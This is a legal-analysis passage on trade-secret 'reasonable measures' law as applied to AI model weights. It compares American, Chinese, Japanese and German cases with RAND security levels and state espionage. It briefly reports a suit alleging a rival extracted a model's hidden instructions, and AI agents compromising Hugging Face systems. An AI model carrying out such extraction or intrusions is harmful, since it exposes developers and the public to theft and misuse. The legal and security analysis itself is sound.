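In August 2025, China's Supreme People's Court protected information close to model weights in a case about software that recognizes the text a user points at with a fingertip. Zhao (2026), in *Trade Secret Adjudication Trends of the Supreme People’s Court IP Tribunal (2025)*, recounts that the developer's former chief technology officer had founded a rival company and recruited key colleagues. The developer took 19 months to build its model, while the rival launched an equivalent product within two months of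 its founding. According to Quan, this was the court's first ruling that core elements of deep learning, such as training code and databases, qualify as trade secrets.

The developer could not inspect the rival's code, so the court had both products tested on the same material. They performed almost identically and made similar mistakes. The court inferred that the rival had used the developer's model and training data, and ordered five defendants to pay 500,000 yuan. Zhao does not report which secrecy measures the developer had taken, so the case offers little guidance on how much security is enough. The test could also mislead a court in a case about weights, because a model trained on another model's answers may make the same mistakes even if nobody took the weights.

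### What Japanese employees can recognize

Japan's Unfair Competition Prevention Act protects information that is useful, not publicly known, and "kept secret". The *Management Guidelines for Trade Secrets* (2003), which the economy ministry (METI) most recently revised in March 2025, explain the last requirement, which the ministry calls secrecy management. The guidelines do not bind judges, but they draw on many lower-court decisions. The Supreme Court had not ruled on these issues when METI made the 2025 revision.

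Under the guidelines, a company has to make its intention to keep information secret clear enough for employees to recognize easily. It can do this through labels, contracts, training and access limits. The purpose is to let employees know in advance what they may not take, so that nobody faces an unexpected accusation later. This is Posner's argument about notice, with much less emphasis on his other reasons for requiring precautions. Citing the scholar Yoshiyuki Tamura, METI acknowledges a different view, that the law rewards companies for making reasonable efforts.

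Because notice matters most, the law requires little technical protection. METI considers it inappropriate to make legal protection conditional on a high degree of security. It advises companies with serious leakage risks to take steps such as disabling USB ports, but says the law does not normally require them. Measures that make the secret recognizable to employees also count in a claim against an intruder, so the owner need not show separate defenses against hackers.

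Under the 2025 revision, a company can store a trade secret in an outside cloud service without losing protection if it manages the information as secret there. If hackers post the secret on the dark web, that alone does not immediately make it public knowledge. But the company may lose protection if it gives secret information to an outside provider of generative AI. A developer whose engineers use another company's coding agent on unreleased training code should therefore check the terms of that service first.

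### Technical measures without a contract

The American courts in *Koch Acton* and *Superb Motors* gave little credit to passwords alone. METI, by contrast, says a login with an ID and password may be enough if employees can plainly see that the information is important to the company and must be kept confidential. In 2008 the Osaka District Court accepted a company's secrecy management even though several employees shared one password, wrote it on a label stuck to the computer, and did not change it after one of them quit. The court saw no reason to deny protection unless the password had become completely meaningless.

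That case probably marks the outer limit. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) reports that a Japanese court looked at building security, logins and internal rules together when it considered a leak from AIST, a national research institute. METI also warns that if an owner took no measures at all, it does not help that an employee privately knew the information was secret.

In China, a single technical measure can satisfy Article 6 if it would normally prevent a leak. Chinese law also partly makes up for the lack of a confidentiality agreement, which defeated the claims of Turret Labs and Negative. Under Article 10 of the 2020 interpretation, a person can owe a duty of confidence without a confidentiality clause if good faith, the purpose of the contract and trade custom show that they should have known the information was secret. Negative's freelancer, who allegedly hid her copying from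 colleagues, would have had a weaker defense in a Chinese court than she had in New York.

German courts recognize both access limits and contracts as secrecy measures. The Federal Labour Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht) accepted a lower court's reasoning that counted the lack of specific contract clauses against the employer, though it did not hold that an owner always needs both contracts and access limits. A developer that relies only on technology would take a considerable risk in Germany.

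Encryption does not legally bar a buyer from examining a product under any of these rules. China's interpretation permits reverse engineering of products obtained openly, so a buyer of a device with encrypted weights would probably be as free to examine it there as the buyer in *Mars v. Teknowledge* was. Japan might still treat the contents as secret for a time, because METI considers information non-public if extracting it from a product takes special skill and considerable time.

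### More valuable secrets

In Germany, a more valuable secret requires stronger protection. The carton maker's measures were inadequate for the value it claimed for its data. A developer that tells a German judge its weights cost billions of dollars gives the judge reason to ask whether its security matched that figure. China also ties the measures to commercial value, in Article 5 of the 2020 interpretation and Article 9 of the 2026 rules.

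In Japan, a trade secret's high value can lower the standard that its owner's secrecy measures must meet. The Intellectual Property High Court held in 2011 that workers who made a plastic resin must have known that the rare manufacturing technology was confidential, and it accepted the company's secrecy management partly for that reason. Engineers at a frontier developer know that the weights are among its most valuable assets, so the developer could argue that even simple measures made clear its intention to keep them secret.

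The two approaches follow from different purposes of the requirement. If precautions show that an owner deserves protection, a more valuable secret calls for more of them, but if they serve mainly to inform employees, an obviously valuable secret needs less explanation. A lawyer could make either argument to American jurors.

### How much certainty a list gives

Because encryption and access limits are on China's list, a developer there knows in advance that they are the right kind of measure, an assurance a German developer lacks. But the Chinese court still has to decide whether the measure would normally prevent a leak, and a defendant can argue that a password shared by 1,500 people would not. A measure can meet this condition even if it sometimes fails. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2025* (2025) describes a ruling on plant-breeding material in which a court accepted measures that prevented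 disclosure in typical circumstances but did not ensure complete secrecy.

The regulator's 2026 list, in 国家市场监督管理总局's *商业秘密保护规定* (2026), omits the condition. It still opens by requiring measures that fit the secret's nature and value, so an official could reject a token precaution. The regulator's text is looser than the court's on timing. Lusheng Law Firm's *New Rules On Administrative Protection Of Trade Secrets* points out that the measures no longer always have to predate the infringement, which could help an owner that did not know of the theft. The firm doubts that this would help an owner that had taken no measures before the theft and never meant to keep the information secret.

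A list also settles only one element of the case. Zhao studied the 11 trade-secret judgments from 2025 that the Supreme People's Court's intellectual-property tribunal had published by early March 2026. In five, the owner lost completely in the lower court and then won on appeal. These 11 are about a fifth of the tribunal's judgments that year and may not be typical, but they suggest that owners in China still face considerable uncertainty at first instance.

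### One security program in several courts

The hypothetical developer that cut its readers from 1,500 to 40 had six access checks, a separate encryption key and logs, all of which would count as listed measures in China. Neither Chinese list mentions confidential computing, but the developer could present it as a way of restricting access or as another reasonable measure.

In Japan, the developer would probably have met the standard even with 1,500 readers. The Fukuoka High Court accepted in 2024 that a company can grant access widely within a department if the work requires it. METI also judges each branch or division separately, so the headquarters would not usually lose its protection because of careless management in a Tokyo office, unless the problem lasted and became known throughout the company.

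Google's confidentiality labels might have caused it more trouble in Japan than its wide internal access did in San Francisco. METI warns that a label loses its effect if a company puts it on large amounts of information that employees naturally see as ordinary. A cartoon marked "Confidential" is one example. Google could reply that its training and employment agreements had made clear anyway that it intended to keep the information secret.

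In Germany, the developer would need to prepare the most. It should name the weights in each contract, describe each control in detail, and explain why the controls suit a file of that value. If it has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, the security goal it set under the code could support the explanation. Regular reviews of its access logs would help it avoid the complaint made about the carton maker, that it had no system of checks.

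Logs should carry more weight as a secrecy measure in the European Union, China and Japan than they did in *Freedom Capital*. China's regulator now lists them, and *Trade Secrets 2026* describes access logs in Japan as an important factor in showing that secrecy management works, although Japan's statute does not require them.

The developer may also find it easier to prove the theft in China. Zhao reports that once an owner shows the defendant had access to the secret and used something substantially similar, the defendant has to prove that it did not infringe. In one of the 11 cases, a designer exploited a flaw in his employer's system to download 37,340 drawings and documents, and joined a competitor four days after resigning. The Supreme People's Court protected all the files and awarded 381.63 million yuan. But China IPR calls Chinese courts' shifting of this burden "spotty", so a developer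 cannot count on it.

If a trade secret is stolen in China and the thief's products reach the United States, the owner can ask the US International Trade Commission to block them. China IPR predicts that the commission will apply American standards in such cases. A developer that chose this route would need the confidentiality agreements that American judges look for, even if a Chinese court would have accepted its encryption alone.

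## How far the legal standard lies below security against states

None of these tests, American or foreign, expressly requires an owner to be able to keep out a foreign intelligence service. American courts require much less, and early in a lawsuit a signed employment contract may be enough.

### A contract and nothing else

Samuel Sherbrooke Corporation insures nursing homes and other businesses connected with its majority shareholder. In 2022 it hired Beau Walker as chief technology officer to build software that uses medical records to predict risks and price policies. According to the complaint, Walker and two of the company's directors then used the software to run a competing insurer.

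To show reasonable measures, the company relied on its employment contract, in which staff promised not to disclose confidential information and agreed that the company owned whatever they invented on the job. The district judge ruled for the defendants on the complaint alone, before either side had presented evidence.

The Fourth Circuit reversed in November 2025. Judge Thacker (2025), in *Samuel Sherbrooke Corporate, Ltd v. Gabriel Mayer*, acknowledged that owners often list measures beyond a contract, such as passwords and limits on access, but saw "no reason to create such a requirement" at the pleading stage. The defendants had also objected that the software might contain public open-source code, and that the complaint did not say whether everyone with access had signed the contract. She answered that the company did not have to prove anything yet, and inferred that the contract applied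 to all employees.

The court in *Negative* reached the opposite result at the same stage, because the company had access controls but had never told its freelancer that anything was secret. A developer that kept its weights on an open shared drive but pleaded that every engineer had signed an agreement covering them would probably reach discovery in the Fourth Circuit. Thacker pointed out that in *InteliClear* the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, had also treated confidentiality provisions as reasonable steps.

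An owner may not even need a signed confidentiality agreement. According to Crowell & Moring's *No Employee NDA?*, a federal judge in Virginia let the claim in *WeightPack v. Mitchell* proceed in July 2026 although the former employee had never signed one. The firm explains that courts look at an owner's measures as a whole.

A jury may expect more. IPWatchdog's *Fourth Circuit Clarifies ‘Reasonable Efforts’ Standard for DTSA Trade Secret Protection* doubts that agreements alone would persuade jurors, because the defendant will list every cheap measure the owner left out. Appeals courts also differ. Greenberg Traurig's *Trade Secrets Year in Review 2025* calls the 2025 decisions on reasonable measures mixed, and the Tenth Circuit required more than normal business precautions in *Snyder*.

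### Too little protection in Abrasic v. Weldcote

Abrasic 90, which traded as CGW, made grinding discs. Its longtime president, Joseph O'Mera, left in 2018 for a competitor, Weldcote Metals, and took a flash drive of information about prices, customers and suppliers. Other employees followed with more files, and one of them deleted traces of her activity from CGW's computers. Judge John Tharp of the federal court in Chicago still refused CGW a preliminary injunction in March 2019.

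Taft's *Best Practices for the Safeguarding of Company Trade Secrets* lists the failings he found. Thirty-nine of CGW's 108 employees could open the shared drive, though many had no need to, and they all had the same password. CGW had not encrypted the files, labeled them or separated them from ordinary ones. It had no confidentiality agreements with the employees, customers and suppliers who had access. Its written policy was so broad that an employee would have broken it by telling his wife about his day at work. CGW did not ask departing employees whether they still had any of the files.

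Tharp wrote that CGW had taken "almost no measures to safeguard the information", as quoted in Epstein Becker Green's *Even if Secret Information Will Not Qualify as a Trade Secret Unless*. His second reason for refusing the injunction was that he found no likely irreparable harm, according to the summary in Midpage's *Abrasic 90 Inc v Weldcote*.

All of the hypothetical developer's staff had signed agreements, and CGW's staff had not. Wide access alone does not explain the result, because about 36% of CGW's staff could open the files, while half of the developer's 3,000 staff could read its weights before it tightened access.

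Even CGW's IT manager, who had no training in data security, recommended limiting access to people who needed it, but the company did not follow her advice. For an AI developer, this is a more worrying detail because frontier developers employ many security specialists, and a defendant could obtain their rejected proposals in discovery. The developer would need to show that it had rejected each one for a reason, such as cost or delay to research.

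Tharp also faulted CGW because its security was not "reasonably consistent with its claim that the information at issue was valuable", according to Winston & Strawn's *Federal Court Rules That Companies Must Adequately Protect Their Information to Claim*. He was writing about a company that had skipped even the simplest precautions, such as typing "confidential" at the top of a spreadsheet, so the phrase may not support a very high standard for weights worth billions of dollars, although read literally it could justify one.

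### An airplane over a chemical plant

Neither *Sherbrooke* nor *Abrasic* involved a skilled outside spy. The best-known American case that did is *E. I. du Pont v. Christopher* (1970).

In March 1969 two photographers, Rolfe and Gary Christopher, took 16 aerial pictures of a plant that DuPont was building in Beaumont, Texas, to make methanol by a secret process. The plant was unfinished, so parts of the process were visible from above, and a skilled person could have worked out the rest from the pictures. DuPont's employees noticed the airplane circling and identified the photographers that afternoon. The Christophers refused to name their client. They argued that they had done nothing wrong, since they had flown in public airspace and had not trespassed or broken any confidence.

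The Fifth Circuit let DuPont's claim go ahead. In the opinion, which WIPO publishes in full, Judge Irving Goldberg refused to make DuPont put a roof over a construction site, at "enormous expense", to stop "nothing more than a school boy's trick". He expected owners to have ordinary fences and roofs, but not to plan for "the unanticipated, the undetectable, or the unpreventable" methods of spying. He thought it unreasonable to require an "impenetrable fortress", a phrase that a California court later borrowed.

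Goldberg's list uses "or", so an attack need fit only one of its terms. A frontier developer can hardly call state theft of model weights unanticipated, because RAND and others have warned about it in public for years. It can still call some attacks unpreventable, since RAND considered SL5 impossible in 2024. A developer could stop many other attacks with SL4 measures, but only at great expense. For those, it would rely on Goldberg's closing remark that the wrong lies in exploiting a gap when defenses "are not reasonably available".

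Three things limit how far a developer can rely on the case. Goldberg was predicting how Texas courts would rule, so his opinion does not bind courts applying the federal statute. He also decided only whether DuPont had stated a claim, and did not examine its other precautions. And in 1970 judges paid less attention to an owner's security. According to IPWatchdog's *Reasonable Efforts Require Care Consistency* (2022), precautions were then one of six factors that a judge could weigh freely, and defendants who had behaved badly gained little by criticizing the owner. One judge compared such a defendant to a car thief who complains that the driver left the keys in the car. Courts began to examine precautions more closely in the 1980s, as states adopted the Uniform Act. A judge today might ask whether DuPont could have hidden the most revealing equipment under a cheap screen.

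### What Congress expected in 1996

Congress had foreign governments in mind when it wrote the federal definition of a trade secret, which now also applies in civil suits. The definition comes from the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, which made trade-secret theft a federal crime. At a House hearing in May 1996, FBI director Louis Freeh testified that the bureau was investigating reports of economic espionage by people or organizations from 23 countries.

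The House Judiciary Committee's *Economic Espionage Act of 1996* (1996) nevertheless explains that an owner need not have taken "every conceivable step" to protect its information. What counts as reasonable would vary from case to case and depend on the nature of the information.

The bill's Senate sponsors, Arlen Specter and Herb Kohl, wrote in a statement in the Congressional Record (1996) that each owner must assess the value of its material, the extent of the threat and the ease of theft, and choose its measures accordingly. They thought it only natural for an owner to limit access to people who need the information and to indicate that it is proprietary, but wrote that "owners need not take heroic or extreme measures".

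Judges do not have to follow such statements, which are not part of the statute. A defendant can also quote the sponsors' phrase about the extent of the threat and argue that the threat to frontier weights is unusually large. But the sponsors knew that foreign intelligence services were after American companies' secrets, and they still gave access limits and labels as their examples. Their statement is hard to read as requiring companies to defeat those services.

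### The accepted measures beside RAND's levels

The measures that courts have accepted are mostly modest. In examples listed by IPWatchdog, one owner put confidentiality notices on its software, required passwords and kept the information in restricted storage. Another had employees sign agreements, limited access to its computers and shredded printouts of source code. Owners who lost had given public tours of their plants without secrecy agreements, or had let employees take job manuals home and keep them after quitting.

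No court appears to have applied RAND's levels to a trade-secret claim, so the comparison below is this report's own. It assumes the owner also has confidentiality agreements, which RAND's scale leaves out.

| Level | Closest measures that courts have accepted | Probable result in an American court (author's comparison) |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Passwords and restricted access to computers | Enough to reach a jury, but weak for a file worth billions |
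| SL2 | Restricted storage and a record of who takes a copy | Probably enough in most cases |
| SL3 | Need-to-know limits and locked rooms, though nothing as strict as approval by several people | Strong evidence, and more than courts appear to require |
| SL4 | Nothing close | Helpful to the owner, but not necessary |
| SL5 | Nothing comparable | Far beyond the "heroic or extreme measures" that Congress did not expect |

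On this comparison, the legal minimum for weights is around SL1 or SL2. RAND designed SL4 to stop standard operations by leading state-level attackers, so the gap is at least two levels. The steps also get bigger toward the top of the scale, where the required number of defense layers doubles from one level to the next.

Developers probably fall somewhere in that gap. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk, Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3. A few might have started on some SL4 measures, while others were still at a much lower level. At the time, some researchers still had weights on their own laptops, which SL2 does not allow. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force and knows the companies well, but described the estimate as personal because developers do not publish their levels. The estimate is also a year and a half old.

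Under its July 2026 policy, Anthropic still does not aim to stop state programs that specifically target it. Its stated goal therefore falls short of SL4, although some of its individual controls may go further.

If these accounts are roughly right, a typical frontier developer could prove reasonable measures in an American court and still lose its weights to a capable state.

### A precaution that pays only for the public

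In *Rockwell*, Posner weighed the cost of a precaution against its benefit to the owner, which helps explain why an owner can meet the legal standard with far weaker security than it would need against a state. That comparison leaves out little when the secret is a printing-press drawing, because the theft hurts hardly anyone else. Theft of model weights can also hurt people with no stake in the company. As Thiergart pointed out, a thief can remove the safety training that a developer added before release.

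Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer is considering isolated storage for its weights. The storage would cost $60 million a year in equipment, staff and slower research, and would cut the chance of a state stealing the weights in a given year from 5% to 1%. A theft would cost the developer $1 billion in lost business and the public another $2 billion in damage from misuse.

- Yearly loss avoided by the developer: (5% − 1%) × $1 billion = $40 million
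- Yearly loss avoided by the public: (5% − 1%) × $2 billion = $80 million
- Yearly cost of the storage: $60 million

The developer would spend $60 million to save $40 million, so it declines. A court that counts only the developer's costs and benefits would call that decision reasonable. But the storage would prevent $120 million of expected harm in total, twice its cost.

In general, let C be the yearly cost of a precaution, d the reduction in the chance of theft, L the owner's loss from a theft, and H the harm to everyone else. The private test stops short whenever

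d × L < C < d × (L + H).

In the example, the developer would buy the storage out of self-interest only if a theft would cost it at least $1.5 billion (C/d). Its loss might be much smaller than the value of the weights, because it would still have the original. An intelligence service that used a stolen model only for its own hacking might take no customers from the developer, yet the harm to the public could be largest in that case.

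The answer also depends on how well the precaution works. If isolated storage reduced the chance of theft by only one percentage point, it would save $30 million a year in total and would not be worth buying even for the public. RAND's experts disagreed about whether anything would seriously hinder the most capable states, so nobody can estimate the real reduction with much confidence.

### Arguments for a higher standard

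A defendant arguing for a stricter standard can start with the three factors Sachdev proposes: the secret's value, how it is stored and who may want it. Frontier weights are near the extreme on each. They cost billions of dollars to produce, they sit in readable form in server memory in several data centers, and foreign governments want them.

Sachdev also gives a practical reason for such a framework. Jurors do not usually know what risks a business faces or what it could do about them, a point from the judicial guide by Menell and colleagues. Without guidance, they may find two-factor sign-in equally impressive for a customer list and for a frontier model. The three factors would correct that mistake, but they do not establish how much more protection is enough for the model. Sachdev recognizes that companies want legal certainty but that the meaning of "reasonable" keeps changing with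 technology.

Law professor Elizabeth Rowe (2009) argues in *Contributory Negligence, Technology, and Trade Secrets* that foreseeable threats should raise the standard. She borrows from accident law, where an injured person who carelessly failed to protect himself may recover nothing. She would hold owners to what they should have known about the risks of digital storage. She reasons that the owner chooses the precautions and is best placed to decide how much risk to run, so it should also bear the consequences. An owner that fails to guard against foreseeable technological intrusions should therefore lose its claim.

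Rowe finds support in the *Restatement (Third) of Unfair Competition* (1995), an influential summary of the law. Under the Restatement, a court deciding whether someone acquired a secret improperly considers how far the owner's failure to take reasonable precautions against "the means in question" made the acquisition easier, and whether the owner could have foreseen those means. On this approach, a developer that guarded its weights only against departing employees would have trouble showing that its precautions were reasonable after a remote intrusion.

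The threats an owner can foresee also change over time. Two lawyers at the firm Weil, writing in Chambers, observe that measures which once stopped stagecoach robbers would not be reasonable against digital piracy. They expect that companies offering AI models to the public may need more than "ordinary NDA-and-password hygiene". They cite a suit in which OpenEvidence, a medical AI company, accused a rival, Pathway, of using a healthcare provider's identification number to gain access to its model and extract the hidden instructions behind it. If an easily found number is enough to gain access, a defendant will argue that the owner did not take reasonable measures.

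Rowe's comparison with accident law is least convincing for theft by a state. Carelessness by the victim traditionally reduces or defeats a claim against someone who was also careless, but not a claim against someone who did harm on purpose. She answers that trade-secret liability is closer to negligence, because it reaches people who merely had reason to know that a secret was stolen. Her answer fits a company that buys weights from a dubious source, but not the hackers who took them.

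Rowe's proposal may also require less of a developer than it first appears to. She asks for a conscious assessment of the risks rather than a checklist. The assessment should take into account the industry, the nature of the secret and how the owner stores it, the measures taken, and the known dangers of those choices. A developer that studied RAND's levels, settled on SL3 and wrote down why it could not yet reach SL4 would have done most of what she asks.

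### Arguments against it

The first problem with a higher standard is waste. The Weil lawyers in Chambers can imagine an arms race in which owners must keep improving their protection just to keep their rights. Owners would spend money guarding information when they could have spent it producing more. Posner had the same worry about precautions that make engineers less productive. Thiergart, who wants much better security than developers have now, also warned that strict government-style compartmentalization would reduce AI companies' productivity too much.

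Hindsight would add to the waste, because a court judges an owner's precautions after someone has got past them, when the missing precaution looks obvious. If jurors could demand protection against states, a developer would not know in advance whether SL3, SL4 or something else would satisfy them. The developer might then buy expensive measures mainly to impress a future jury.

A higher standard would also do little to serve the requirement's purposes. Precautions give notice, help show that the secret is valuable, and make an innocent explanation for a rival's copy less believable. A developer with signed agreements, 40 readers and a separate encryption key has already achieved most of this. Adding a completely isolated network would make theft harder, but it would add little evidence of the weights' value or of a thief's guilt. The Senate sponsors wanted the definition to tell employees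 and others what they were not allowed to take, and wrote in the Congressional Record that they did not mean it to impose any requirements on companies.

The penalty also fits the problem badly, because an owner that fails the test loses its claim against everyone, including an engineer who took the weights to a rival. In the numerical example, the isolated storage costs the developer $20 million a year more than it is worth to the developer. Suppose courts made the storage a condition of trade-secret protection. If the developer valued its right to sue at $30 million a year, it would buy the storage, and the public would gain. If it valued the right at $10 million, it would not buy the storage. The state could then steal the weights as easily as before, and any rival could take them without fear of a trade-secret suit.

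A subsidy would achieve the same result for less money. Paying the developer slightly more than $20 million a year would persuade it to install the storage, which saves the public $80 million. Thiergart suggested similar incentives in 2025, such as cheaper electricity or exemptions from building rules for developers that reach a given security level. Legislators could also require the measure. Either way, the developer would keep its right to sue even if it fell short.

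The arguments against requiring protection from states are therefore stronger, at least for measures as costly as those at SL4 and SL5, but they are much weaker for cheap precautions that also hinder states. Hardware security keys, prompt software updates and limiting read access to a few people stop many attacks by criminals and departing employees, so an owner already has reason to adopt them. A court can require these precautions without making the owner responsible for national security.

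AI may also make some expensive attacks cheap. In her May 2025 talk, Thiergart cited a case from the previous week in which someone had used OpenAI's o3 model to find an unknown flaw in Linux, the operating system that most servers run. Since then, AI agents have compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems. As ordinary criminals become able to afford methods that once needed a state's budget, owners will have to resist those methods to meet the ordinary standard. The legal minimum would then rise even if no court decided that owners must keep out states.

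### Why state theft rarely tests the standard

A court can rule on whether an owner should have stopped a state from stealing its secrets only if somebody brings a case, and very few such thefts lead to one. The House Judiciary Committee partly explained why in 1996. Companies often gave up on suing because they could not collect money from foreign governments with few assets in the United States. They also lacked the investigative resources to prove who had taken the information. Prosecutors also have difficulty reaching a spy who stays in his own country.

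The prosecution of Pangang Group ran for years without settling anything about security. Prosecutors accused Pangang, a steel and titanium group owned by the Chinese state, and three of its subsidiaries of scheming to steal DuPont's method of making titanium dioxide, a white pigment. According to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*, prosecutors had never before charged a company owned by the Chinese government under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996.

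Prosecutors alleged that Chinese officials made the method a priority in the early 1990s and turned to Walter Liew, an engineer in California, who recruited DuPont employees to get it. Between 1998 and 2011 he allegedly signed contracts worth about $28 million with the Pangang companies. Liew was within reach of the American courts, and prosecutors indicted him in 2011. He was convicted in 2014, and a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

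The companies were much harder to bring to trial. Prosecutors charged them in 2012 but could not validly deliver the summons, because the district court ruled that handing it to an American affiliate was not enough. That problem helped prompt a change in the federal rules in 2016. The companies then claimed the immunity given to foreign states. The Ninth Circuit rejected the claim under the immunity statute in 2021 because the Chinese government did not directly own a majority of the companies. It rejected a second version of the claim, under common law, in 2025.

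The trial began on July 7, 2026. On July 13 the Justice Department dropped the charges with prejudice, so it cannot bring them again, and gave no reason. Sidley thinks that conduct so old and spread across borders was hard to prove, but nobody outside the government can tell whether DuPont's security affected the decision. The case's remaining precedents concern summonses and immunity.

When a case does reach a verdict, the defendant is usually a person who had access or worked as a go-between, like Liew. Ding was a Google employee using his own account, and the judge later threw out the counts that tied his thefts to the Chinese government. In such cases, the jury considers whether the owner took reasonable measures against an insider and has no reason to decide whether those measures should have stopped an intelligence service breaking in from abroad.

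The most likely test case for weights would be a civil suit against a company that received them from a state and sold a service in the United States. The owner would have to prove that the company knew, or had reason to know, where the weights came from. DuPont faced a similar problem in Beaumont. It did not know who had hired the photographers, so it sued them, and the district judge ordered them to name their client. The company with the weights would probably argue that the owner had ignored years of public warnings about state theft.
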